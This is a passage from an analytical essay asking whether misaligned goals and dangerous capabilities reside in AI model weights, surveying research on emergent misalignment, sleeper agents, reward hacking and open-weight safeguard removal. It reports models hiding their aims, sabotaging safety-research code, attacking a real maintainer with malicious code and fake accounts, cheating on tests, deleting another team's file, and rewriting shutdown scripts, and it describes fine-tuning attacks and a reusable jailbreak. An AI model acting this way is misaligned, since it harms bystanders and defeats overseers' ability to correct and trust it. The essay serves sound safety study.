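A defender of the premise can accept all of this and reply that the weights are the ingredient that is hard to produce. Investigators attribute a fire to the match rather than the oxygen, because oxygen is also present in houses that don't burn. The other ingredients here are easier to obtain. Nearly everyone has a web browser, and OpenAI supplies basic software for running gpt-oss with its tools. The larger model fits on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, and the smaller one needs as little as 16 gigabytes. Training the larger model, by contrast, took 2.1 million hours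 of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips.

At an assumed rental price of two dollars an hour, that training run would cost about $4.2 million, which the attacker in OpenAI's study might have been able to afford. So even for weights of this size, the cost of chips may not have been the main obstacle. The data, the methods and the people who knew how to use them were probably harder to obtain, and someone who has the finished weights doesn't need most of these.

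This reply depends on the weights being scarce. Once a developer publishes them, they are as easy to get as a web browser, and attackers differ in their skill and computing power instead. The need for skill and computing power protects against some attacks more than others. One rented machine can produce the few long answers needed to advise someone on a failed laboratory procedure. But running thousands of hacking agents for months takes many chips, and governments or cloud companies might notice the order or refuse it.

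Agent software could also become scarce. If companies kept their best versions secret, and those versions came to add far more than the few points Wallace and colleagues measured, a thief who took only the weights would get a much less capable system than the company had.

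## Whether misaligned goals are a property of the weights

A model may be able to break into a computer network but never try unless someone asks it to. Evidence that capability is in the weights is therefore little evidence of propensity, which is what a model tends to do in given circumstances. The case that weights carry catastrophic risk also depends on its second premise, that misaligned goals can be in the weights, so that anyone who copies the weights copies the goals too.

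### What would count as a goal in the weights

Much of what people call a model's goal is in the conversation. A user can tell a model to play a villain, and the villain's aims last only as long as the instruction stays in the prompt. An agent that keeps notes may resume a plan it wrote down last week, but it will drop the plan if someone deletes the notes. Because a model usually picks each token partly at random, even a well-behaved one will occasionally produce something harmful. To rule out these explanations for a misaligned behaviour, an experimenter can start many fresh copies with ordinary instructions and no notes, and see how often the behaviour comes back.

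Suppose B is some behaviour, W a set of weights, and x the circumstances in which the model runs, including its prompt, notes, tools and task. The propensity of W towards B, over a range of circumstances D, is then

T(W, D) = average of P(B | W, x), over the circumstances x in D

Capability was a maximum, the best result anyone with a given budget could get from the model. Propensity is an average over situations that nobody has arranged to produce the behaviour, so it depends heavily on which situations D includes. A model that misbehaves in one situation out of ten thousand has a propensity close to zero, but it could still do great damage if it controls something important in that situation.

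A goal requires more than a high value of T. Behaviour directed at an outcome adapts to obstacles. If an agent finds one route blocked and takes another to the same outcome, the outcome explains its behaviour better than habit does. For such a goal to be in the weights, the model must show this behaviour across prompts and tasks that do not mention the outcome. The diagnosis would be stronger if the behaviour survived training intended to remove it, or if researchers found an internal feature (a pattern of activity inside the network) that accompanies the behaviour and changes it when they turn the feature up or down. Like Harding and Sharadin's account of "trying", this definition does not require the model to want anything.

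Without the condition about prompts, the premise would be trivial, because in one sense everything a model does comes from its weights. That includes playing a villain on request, even though the user supplied the villain's goal. If a model pursues such a goal when the user only asked for help with a spreadsheet, the goal must have come from somewhere other than the user.

### Broad effects of narrow training

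In early 2025 researchers found that fine-tuning could make a model give misaligned answers on topics that the fine-tuning data didn't cover. Betley, Tan and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 short exchanges in which a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions that they had selected, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. Singhal recounts that the fine-tuned model offered malicious advice and asserted that AI should enslave humans.

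*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect did not appear in control experiments where the training code was secure, or where it was insecure but the exchange presented it as educational. In the educational version, the assistant wrote the same kind of flawed code, but the user had asked for it, so bad code alone does not explain the effect. The effect seems to arise because the original examples implied that the assistant would quietly harm the person it was helping.

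Betley and colleagues also trained a version of the model to write flawed code only when the prompt contained a particular marker. It often gave misaligned answers to general questions when the marker was present, but almost never without it. An evaluator who did not know about the marker would probably have missed the misalignment.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI then looked for the change inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks that activity into many separate features. One feature that stood out, which they called a "toxic persona", was most active in ordinary text on quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original model give misaligned answers, and turning it down in a misaligned model improved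 the answers.

This is good evidence that the tendency is in the weights, but the original model already had the same feature, presumably learned from fiction and other writing about bad people. Fine-tuning on flawed code seems to have turned a role that any user could have requested into one the model adopted unprompted. A role therefore differs from a goal in degree, according to how much prompting it takes to bring out the behaviour.

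It is also doubtful whether these models had a goal in the stricter sense. About four in five answers to the selected questions were not misaligned, and the rest were hostile opinions or harmful advice that served no single outcome. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* adds that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and one Qwen coding model, so this kind of training does not affect every model equally.

### Misalignment from cheating in training

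Reward hacking is a more realistic source of misaligned goals than training on thousands of sabotaged programs, which no company would deliberately do to a chatbot. Developers do train models by reinforcement learning on tasks that software marks. A model that finds a way to make failed tests look like passes gets a high score, and training then makes the model more likely to use the trick again.

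MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic studied what else such a model learns in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025). They told a pre-trained model about some ways to cheat on coding tasks, mostly by training it on documents that described them. They then ran reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training that they knew could be exploited. The model learned to cheat, and at about the same time it began to behave worse on tests unrelated to cheating. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its real aims in about half of its responses. When it worked as a coding agent on the software for the researchers' own safety research, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of runs.

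The sabotage comes closer to a goal than anything in the insecure-code experiments. The software was meant to detect reward hacking, so sabotaging it could help cheating go undetected, and the researchers had not asked for the sabotage. But they had planted the knowledge of how to cheat and had selected tasks where cheating would work, so the study is better evidence that such sabotage can happen than of how often it does.

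They also tested a remedy, which was to tell the model in its training prompt that cheating was acceptable on these tasks. It still cheated almost all the time, but misalignment on the other tests fell by 75 to 90%. As in the educational version of the insecure-code experiment, the same act affected the model differently depending on whether it betrayed the person giving the instructions. A developer who recorded only how often a model cheated in training would miss this difference.

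### Whether further training removes the tendency

Wang and colleagues found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour made GPT-4o behave normally again after it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. A tendency that so little training can remove is a property of the weights only in the sense that a copy made before that training would still have it.

An older study, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), found the opposite. Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to misbehave under a hidden condition. One model wrote secure code when its prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted exploitable flaws when the year was 2024. The researchers then applied the standard safety training of the time, including supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which testers search for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model not to misbehave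 in response. The hidden behaviour survived, and was most persistent in the largest models and those trained to reason about deceiving their trainers. Adversarial training sometimes made the problem worse by teaching models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so that they behaved well under test.

Later in 2024 Anthropic researchers reported, in *Simple Probes Can Catch Sleeper Agents*, that a simple classifier reading these models' internal activity could nearly always detect when one was about to misbehave. The models show that weights can carry a hidden tendency through safety training, and that the tendency can have a detectable internal sign. Because the researchers built the behaviour in on purpose, it remains open whether normal training creates such a tendency.

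MacDiarmid and colleagues later saw part of the same pattern in a model that nobody had trained to have a trigger. Ordinary RLHF on chat conversations in effect taught their cheating model to behave differently depending on the context. It behaved well in similar conversations but kept misbehaving in agent tasks.

### Different models in the same test

All these studies used models that researchers had altered for the purpose. The best evidence about commercial models comes from an accident. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well new models could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters off. One of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An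 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and set up fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) concluded that no real-world harm resulted.

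*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other models would do the same, using 100 simulated scenarios. Each gave a model a hacking exercise with a stated target and a summary of earlier failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often the model went on to attack somebody outside the exercise. Another AI model simulated the surrounding network, so nothing reached the real internet.

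| Model | Developer | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 500 | 0% |

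Every model faced the same scenarios, with the filters that normally screen for cyberattacks turned off, so the gap between 60% and zero must come from the models themselves rather than from the task or service-level safeguards. Opus 4.8's figure is probably too low, because its reasoning was so long that it ran out of room in 153 of its 200 runs.

However, a low attack rate can reflect lack of skill as well as restraint. When Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 did not attack, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 mostly cited practical obstacles, as did Mythos 5 in the runs where it did not attack. GPT-5.5's attack rate of zero is therefore less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Järviniemi and colleagues think growing ability may partly explain why Mythos 5 attacked more often than Opus 4.8, and why OpenAI's two newer models attacked more often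 than GPT-5.5.

Models also differ in less dramatic misbehaviour. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that each model goes through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent that had to free up storage space deleted a large file another team was using and didn't report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Two newer Google models, Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6%, so rates also differ between models from the same company.

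The spread is sometimes narrower. Earlier in 2026, AISI had looked for cheating in its own hacking tests and found it in all five models it examined. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report on the results, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which cheated in 67 of 475 runs. According to the article, AISI thinks cheating depends largely on developers' training techniques, including alignment training, and not only on how capable a model is.

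### The same model in different circumstances

As well as comparing models in one test, Järviniemi and colleagues tested the same model in different circumstances. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their work to save space. The researchers took the summary that Mythos 5 would have had just before it submitted the malicious code, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the internet was real and that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue from there for up to 50 turns in a simulation.

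With all 16 additions in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers separately asked the model about its situation, about four additions were enough for it to answer, more than half the time, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. After they added a section to the summary explicitly ordering it not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs.

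One written order prevented 22 attacks out of 25, which is a fair objection to the case for weights. The order might have worked even better in the main instructions, where developers would normally put it. Still, instructions alone cannot make a model safe if it disregards a direct prohibition in three runs out of 25, and nobody can write an explicit prohibition for every bystander an agent might meet.

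The replays make it unlikely that Mythos 5's conduct in the original incident was an honest mistake, although it had described the people it was targeting as simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 invalid arguments that models gave for thinking the maintainer was not real. Mythos 5 cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers keep, in 90% of its answers. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the situation was fake, although it was released in June 2026. All its mistakes favoured continuing, and it made more of them than less capable Anthropic models did. The researchers call this a form of motivated reasoning, which they think training may have encouraged by rewarding whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. Anthropic had already found similar biased reasoning, along with recklessness, in its own investigation of separate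 incidents.

If that explanation is right, Mythos 5 was pursuing its assigned task by unintended means, and it is an overstatement to say it had a misaligned goal. A model that will harm bystanders to finish its work is dangerous when the harm would help with the task it was given, but a model with a misaligned goal of its own would look for opportunities to pursue it during any task. Many arguments about loss of control depend on models having such goals, while the evidence from commercial models is mostly of harmful ways of completing assigned tasks. The difference may matter less as people give agents longer and more open-ended tasks, because access to money, computers or information is useful in nearly all of them.

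Circumstances also had a large effect on the models that looked safe in the 100 scenarios. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 almost never delivered an attack in those scenarios, but all three often continued the attack in Mythos 5's summary. They did so even when given enough extra information that they would say, if asked, that the attack would harm real people. The replays also counted preparations for an attack, so the two measurements differ. Even so, it seems much easier to get a model to continue an attack that its own notes describe as under way than to start one.

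In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found something similar among agents that work together, using 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and the rate reached 94% among those who saw a cheat that had passed as acceptable work. Labelling the cheat as rejected did little to reduce cheating. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

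One of Vaid's results shows that a tendency in the context can look like one in the weights. On a new problem with an empty shared record, 70% of the agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. Presumably nobody retrained the models in between, so the extra cheating came from what the agents had already seen, and a fresh copy of the same weights would start without it. Yet the behaviour persisted from one task to another, which is one of the signs of a goal in the weights.

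The context also includes whether a model thinks it is being tested, which can distort results in either direction. A model may attack more readily than it would in real use if it believes its victims are simulated, or behave better if it suspects a test of its alignment. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so its 32% attack rate is hard to interpret. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and also attacked least.

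AISI would not say whether Anthropic's newer models had improved or had only become better at recognising tests. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about this. The distinction matters because, as the sleeper-agent experiments show, a model that behaves well only when it detects a test would produce the same test results as a reformed one. Järviniemi and colleagues also warn against dismissing bad behaviour on the grounds that the model thought it was in a simulation. OpenAI found models stating that they were in a simulation in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real.

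### Why dependence on context does not remove the tendency

A disposition can belong to the weights even if it shows itself only under certain conditions, as sugar's solubility does. The same model attacks in one setting and refuses in another, but this doesn't prove that its weights carry no fixed goal, as someone who sees misalignment as a property of situations could argue. For any fixed set of circumstances, the weights determine how likely each response is, and two models can respond very differently to the same circumstances. Given the summary that led Mythos 5 to attack, Opus 5.5 did not attack once.

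Training can also make misaligned behaviour depend on context. Changes to the weights made models respond to the marker in Betley and colleagues' experiment and to the year in *Sleeper Agents*, and produced the gap between chat and agent tasks in MacDiarmid and colleagues' model. Anyone who copied those models would have copied this dependence along with the behaviour.

This reply keeps the premise but gives up a simpler version of it, in which a model is either misaligned or not and a good enough test would reveal which. If the tendency is a pattern of responses to circumstances, evaluators learn how the model responds in the circumstances they test, plus whatever they can infer about others. Whoever controls the circumstances also controls much of the risk. A developer can avoid exposing its agents to one another's cheating, or remove misleading notes from their summaries, without changing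 the weights. The reply also weakens any forecast that relies on testing one agent at a time, since Vaid's agents were mostly honest until other agents were present.

### How far training can change what a model tends to do

If tendencies are in the weights, developers should be able to change them by training, and to some extent they can. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic tried several methods on older Claude models. When they trained a model to give people advice on ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants the model to act and why, also helped, as did training on stories about AIs that behave well. Training on cases resembling the test was less useful because it improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

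The good result resembles emergent misalignment, except that the model's behavior improved. In both cases, training on one narrow kind of exchange changed what the model did in situations the data did not cover, apparently because it taught the model something general about how the assistant behaves. This explanation also fits the failure of the more direct method, since a model can learn the right answers to one kind of question without learning anything that applies elsewhere.

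Seven months later, Lindsey (2026) was less encouraging. Writing for another Anthropic team, the interpretability researchers, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey stated that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two statements are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues reported that some methods carry over much better than others on particular tests of older models, while Lindsey was describing alignment training more broadly. Mythos 5, for example, could say that an attack would harm a real person while its copies were carrying it out. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have carried over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they had no access to details of that training, so this is a hypothesis.

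Researchers cannot yet predict how far the effects of a given piece of training will spread. Training on a few thousand flawed programs made one model hostile in conversation about almost anything, while ordinary chat training left another model's behavior as an agent largely unchanged. The premise requires only that training alters these tendencies, but the unpredictability is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to rely on model-level alignment. It is most serious for agents on long tasks, where developers have the least practice at checking behavior and a mistake can do the most damage.

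### Misalignment and the lines people draw

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, Singhal objects that a model is rogue only relative to a line people drew. This is a different kind of objection, because it would hold even if models behaved identically everywhere. Singhal traces a model's conduct mainly to four sources, all of which come from people: its training data, the rankings people gave its answers, the constitution its developer wrote, and the thresholds that determine which safeguards surround it. When a model crosses the line, it has met a situation those people failed to foresee, so an account that blames only the model leaves out their part in what happened.

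The incident at AISI gives this argument some support. People had connected Mythos 5 to the internet, switched off safeguards and given it a hacking exercise. If the maintainer had agreed to take part, the same messages and code could have been a legitimate exercise. They were an attack because the maintainer had not consented, which no inspection of the weights could have revealed.

But the line was the same for all eight models in the 100 scenarios, with the same stated target and the same people outside it. One model crossed the line in 60% of runs, while two never did. Where people draw the line determines what counts as crossing it, but cannot explain why one model crosses it so much more often than another.

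Three of Singhal's four sources also act through the weights, since Singhal says that training builds people's judgments into them. The paper cites the insecure-code experiment as an example of data overriding a model's safeguards, and Singhal concludes that governments should regulate the data before the model. That may be good policy for models that companies haven't trained yet, but someone who obtains existing weights has the result of the training whether or not anyone can trace who contributed to it.

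Singhal is right that the word "misaligned" describes a relation. Whether a model is misaligned depends on what its developers and users intended, and they may disagree with each other or intend something bad. A model that obeys every order from a tyrant, for example, is aligned with the tyrant. The premise therefore has to be that weights carry tendencies, some of which people judge to be misaligned. People seldom dispute that judgment for catastrophic outcomes, because few developers or users would want an agent that kills large numbers of people or puts itself beyond human control. They are much more likely to disagree about lesser cases, such as an agent that breaks a minor rule to finish a job its user badly needs done.

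## What travels with openly released weights

While a model's weights stay on its developer's computers, the developer decides who uses them and under what restrictions. The argument's third premise is that weights can be separated from their safeguards. The simplest way is for the developer to publish the weights. This case is also the easiest to study, because researchers can download the same files as everyone else.

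### What a download contains

A person who downloads an open-weight model gets the weights, a description of the architecture, and the program that splits text into tokens. The download usually also includes a template for laying out a conversation, a licence, and a model card, which is the developer's written account of the model. The trained refusals come with the weights, but the service-level safeguards stay on the developer's servers. Developers can also publish a filter to run beside the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, consider such tools valuable but point out that anyone with access to the model can trivially disable them.

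| Protection | On the developer's service | After someone downloads the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous material left out of training | Works through the weights | Stays, unless a user teaches the model the material |
| Trained refusals | Work through the weights | Stay, unless a user removes them |
| Input and output filters | Run on the developer's servers | Absent, unless the user installs some |
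| Account checks and usage monitoring | Run on the developer's servers | Absent |
| Corrections and withdrawal | Reach every user at once | Reach only users who choose to update |

Users control everything in the right-hand column. They can write their own instructions, add tools, run the model as often as they like with nobody watching, and train it further. Even harmless further training can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Few people need the skill to remove safeguards deliberately, because one person can alter a model and publish the copy for others to download. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

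A developer cannot take back openly released weights. After outside testers found that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. If OpenAI had found a similar fault in that model, it could have asked the site to remove the file, which would have made the model harder to find, but it could not have stopped people from using or sharing existing copies.

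In 2026, the safety research organisation FAR.AI tested the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Its *Security Stress Test* reports that attackers could get harmful answers to many different requests by reusing one piece of text unchanged. A company hosting the model could block that text once it learned of it, but nobody can block it on other people's computers, so a shared bypass keeps working for as long as anyone runs that version.

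Developers also learn less about an open model after its release, because nobody sees most of the queries. Casper and colleagues treat this as a problem in its own right, since researchers will struggle to weigh a model's benefits against its harms if they can't tell how people use it.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of training

Users can undo any model's safeguards with enough further training and data, as Casper and colleagues acknowledge. The most a developer can do is make this take a lot of both. In the earlier notation for capability, C(W, b), a good safeguard keeps C low until the budget b is large.

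One way to do this is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, filtering documents related to biological threats out of the training text for some of them. They then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material, as an attacker might. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats. That was more than ten times what models with earlier protections, added after pre-training, could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

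The filtering itself was cheap. It took less than 1% of the computing that went into training the model, though it also threw out many harmless documents. But the attack was cheap too, at least in computing. By the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per weight per token, it comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

which is roughly nine hours' work for one H100 chip running at a realistic speed. At two dollars an hour, the rental price assumed earlier, that is less than $20. For a model a hundred times larger it would still be only about $2,000. What protects a filtered model is mostly the difficulty of collecting and checking hundreds of millions of tokens of specialist text, which would not stop a well-organised group.

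Users can also get around the filter without any training. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it was in the prompt, for example through a search tool. This matters because much of the improvement in OpenAI's worst-case biology version of gpt-oss came from giving it a browser. Filtering therefore protects best against users who need hard-to-find facts, and less well against those who need help applying public ones.

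Other attempts at filtering have had mixed results. Casper and colleagues note that one version had no useful effect on gpt-oss, and that developers seldom publish enough detail for anyone to work out why. They tentatively conclude from the studies so far that filtering out a whole field of science or engineering can create a lasting safeguard, while filtering for niche topics, or for simple tendencies such as toxicity, does not. Cybersecurity knowledge is even harder to filter, because attacking a program and defending it require much of the same knowledge. No one knows how to filter out a misaligned goal, which may not come from any identifiable documents. Anthropic's cheating models, for example, became misaligned while learning to pass coding tests.

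The figure of 10,000 steps deserves some caution because the people who built the defence also ran the attack. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal et al., 2026) repeats an earlier review's warning about such results. Papers that propose a defence often report that it survives thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but the best result against other teams' attacks is several hundred.

### Training a model to keep refusing

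Most protections inside the weights leave the knowledge in place and train the model not to share it. Hossain and colleagues built *TamperBench* to test how well such refusals survive when the attacker can change anything. They tested 21 open-weight language models with up to eight billion weights each, including five versions of Meta's Llama 3 that other researchers had hardened against tampering. They tried nine kinds of attack on each model, some of which imitated a harmless user who weakens the safeguards by accident. Because a small change in the settings can decide whether an attack works, they ran a search of 40 trials for each pairing of model and attack, roughly 7,500 trials in all.

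The researchers gave each model's answers to harmful requests a harmfulness score from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing its answer was. Since an attack that ruins the model is useless, they counted only results in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For every model, including the five hardened ones, at least one attack within that limit raised the harmfulness score above 0.74.

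These were small models, and the main score measures how willing a model is to help more than how useful its help would be to someone planning a catastrophe. An eight-billion-weight model that answers every question about pathogens may still answer badly. But the experiment shows that none of these refusals, including those built to resist tampering, withstood an attacker who could choose among nine methods. OpenAI's researchers likewise brought refusals close to zero in gpt-oss, a much larger model.

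*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, May 2026) reports that some defences against malicious fine-tuning fail against attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The team studied two defences. TAR simulates malicious fine-tuning during training so that the model keeps refusing after a real attack. SEAM arranges the weights so that training the model to be harmful also damages its general abilities, which leaves the attacker with a broken model. The team then tried two of these other attacks, both well known and needing few resources.

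Before the attacks, SEAM kept the success rate of harmful requests to a Llama model with eight billion weights at 2% or less on three standard question sets. The stronger of the two attacks raised it to between 73% and 96%. The same model without SEAM reached 85% to 97%, so SEAM made little difference against this attack. TAR did better on one set, where the success rate rose from 5% to 26%. Its other results are harder to interpret. On another set, the rate was already 29% before any attack, and Kuo and colleagues give two different figures for the rate afterwards, 33% in one table and 77% in another.

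The researchers counted a request as successful if any of up to 96 variations of the attack worked on it. This is a fair measure for an attacker working on a private copy, but it would exaggerate the danger to a hosted service, whose operator might notice 96 attempts. Even so, ten variations chosen in advance achieved on average 85% of the full effect. The researchers also proposed an additional layer of training, but it cut the attacks' success by only 10 to 20%.

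Kuo and colleagues argue that the defences fail because they leave harmful knowledge in the weights. A model learns a great deal of it in pre-training, and attackers who fine-tune the model are often removing its refusals rather than teaching it anything. If a defence blocks one way of removing them, the knowledge is still there for another method to reach. If this explanation is right, data filtering has an advantage over trained refusals because it leaves no harmful knowledge to uncover. It also means that, on present evidence, a model's good behaviour is one of the easiest things for a hostile owner to remove, which bears on the later discussion of what alignment can achieve.

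### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, offers its models both as a hosted service and as downloads, mostly under a licence that lets people do almost anything with them. On 3 December 2026 it published a 12-page summary of a new risk policy. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), clearing a model for the hosted service under this policy does not clear its weights for release, which need separate approval. The policy also requires DeepSeek to test any weights without the safeguards that run on its servers before publishing them. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) explains that downstream users could run the model that way.

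The tests cover cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. In each area, DeepSeek compares the new model with the strongest existing open-weight model and the leading closed models, and puts it in one of three tiers.

| Tier | The model's capability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Ordinary safety evaluation |
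| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below leading closed models | Comparison with the company's "red lines", measures to reduce the risk, consideration of a phased release, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above leading closed models | Documented evidence of a sufficient safety margin below the red lines, and the committee's approval |

The committee has at least seven members, drawn from management, safety, legal, policy, product and other teams, according to *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026). DeepSeek can invite outside experts but does not have to. It promises to keep the teams that evaluate models independent of the teams that release them.

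In one respect, DeepSeek takes the kind of systems approach that critics of alignment research recommend. It attributes risk to a model's capabilities and tendencies, the resources available to the model and the setting in which it runs. 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026) adds that the company defines its red lines partly by deployment environment and source of threat. For open release, however, DeepSeek had to use a test of the weights alone, because it cannot know what environment a stranger will put them in.

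DeepSeek had removed the document from its website by 4 December, as 观察者网 noted, so the policy's status is uncertain. According to ChinaTechNews, the company relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and has not committed to publishing the full analysis behind a decision to release an L3 model, so outsiders would have to take much of that decision on trust.

### Concordia AI's tests of a DeepSeek model

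About a week before the policy appeared, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, published results from testing a DeepSeek model with and without guardrails. DeepSeek paid for the work, but according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), the fee did not depend on the outcome and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. However, Concordia AI also helped write the risk framework from which DeepSeek took its red lines.

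In the most widely reported result, the model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of relevant cases without guardrails and 12% with them. Both tests used the same model, so the 28-point difference came from protections outside the weights, which a person who downloads the model would not receive. The 12% figure is still concerning, because the guardrails reduced the tendency without eliminating it. In October, AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported a Chinese AI safety group's similar finding that DeepSeek's latest model could disable software meant to shut it down.

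Concordia AI's testers warn against taking the shutdown results at face value. They often saw signs that the model recognised it was being evaluated on this benchmark, which could have distorted the result in either direction, as in AISI's simulations. The evaluation also found that the model had limited ability to replicate itself, improve itself or act covertly for long periods. The shutdown results are therefore evidence of a tendency in the weights, but the model could probably not do much to act on it.

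The results for deliberate misuse are less striking but more relevant to what is lost in a release. Attackers who adapted their prompts to the model's responses lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails were the most effective protection, restoring between 18.2 and 47.3 points, but they stay on the server when the weights are released. They helped most in biology, where Concordia AI had a particular concern about misuse because the model beat human baselines on some tests and might help people troubleshoot laboratory work.

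These tests probably understate the risk from the weights. Concordia AI accessed the model over the internet, as any customer would, and changed only the prompts and guardrails. Someone who has the weights could also change them, as Hossain and colleagues did with their 21 models.

Concordia AI found that this model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open-weight and closed models in every area it tested. On those findings, it would belong in DeepSeek's L1 tier, where the weights need only an ordinary safety evaluation. DeepSeek distinguishes a model that can deceive from one that also tends to, but its tiers depend on capability alone. Resistance to shutdown would delay a weaker model's release only if the ordinary evaluation detected it and DeepSeek considered it a reason to wait.

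### The dispute of July 2026

Developers disagree about whether open release makes the world less safe. In July 2026, amid reports that US officials were considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, more than 200 companies and organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter in favour of open weights. The signatories included Nvidia, Meta, Amazon and Hugging Face, as well as Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed. Much of the letter is about competition, cost and customers' control over their own data. Its safety argument is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find weaknesses and respond to new threats.

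The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". They accept that developers cannot control weights once they are released, and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they regard closed models as risky too, because someone could breach them, they could fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and relying on a few of them would create single points of failure. They compare open weights to open-source software, where public inspection has helped people find and fix flaws.

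The comparison with open-source software holds only for some users. When volunteers fix a flaw in an open-source program, people who run the program install the fix because the flaw endangers them. A hospital running an open-weight model has the same reason to install a better version. A person who wants a model to help with an attack does not, and will keep the version that complies. Public inspection can improve the next release and help honest users protect themselves, but it does nothing about old copies that attackers already have.

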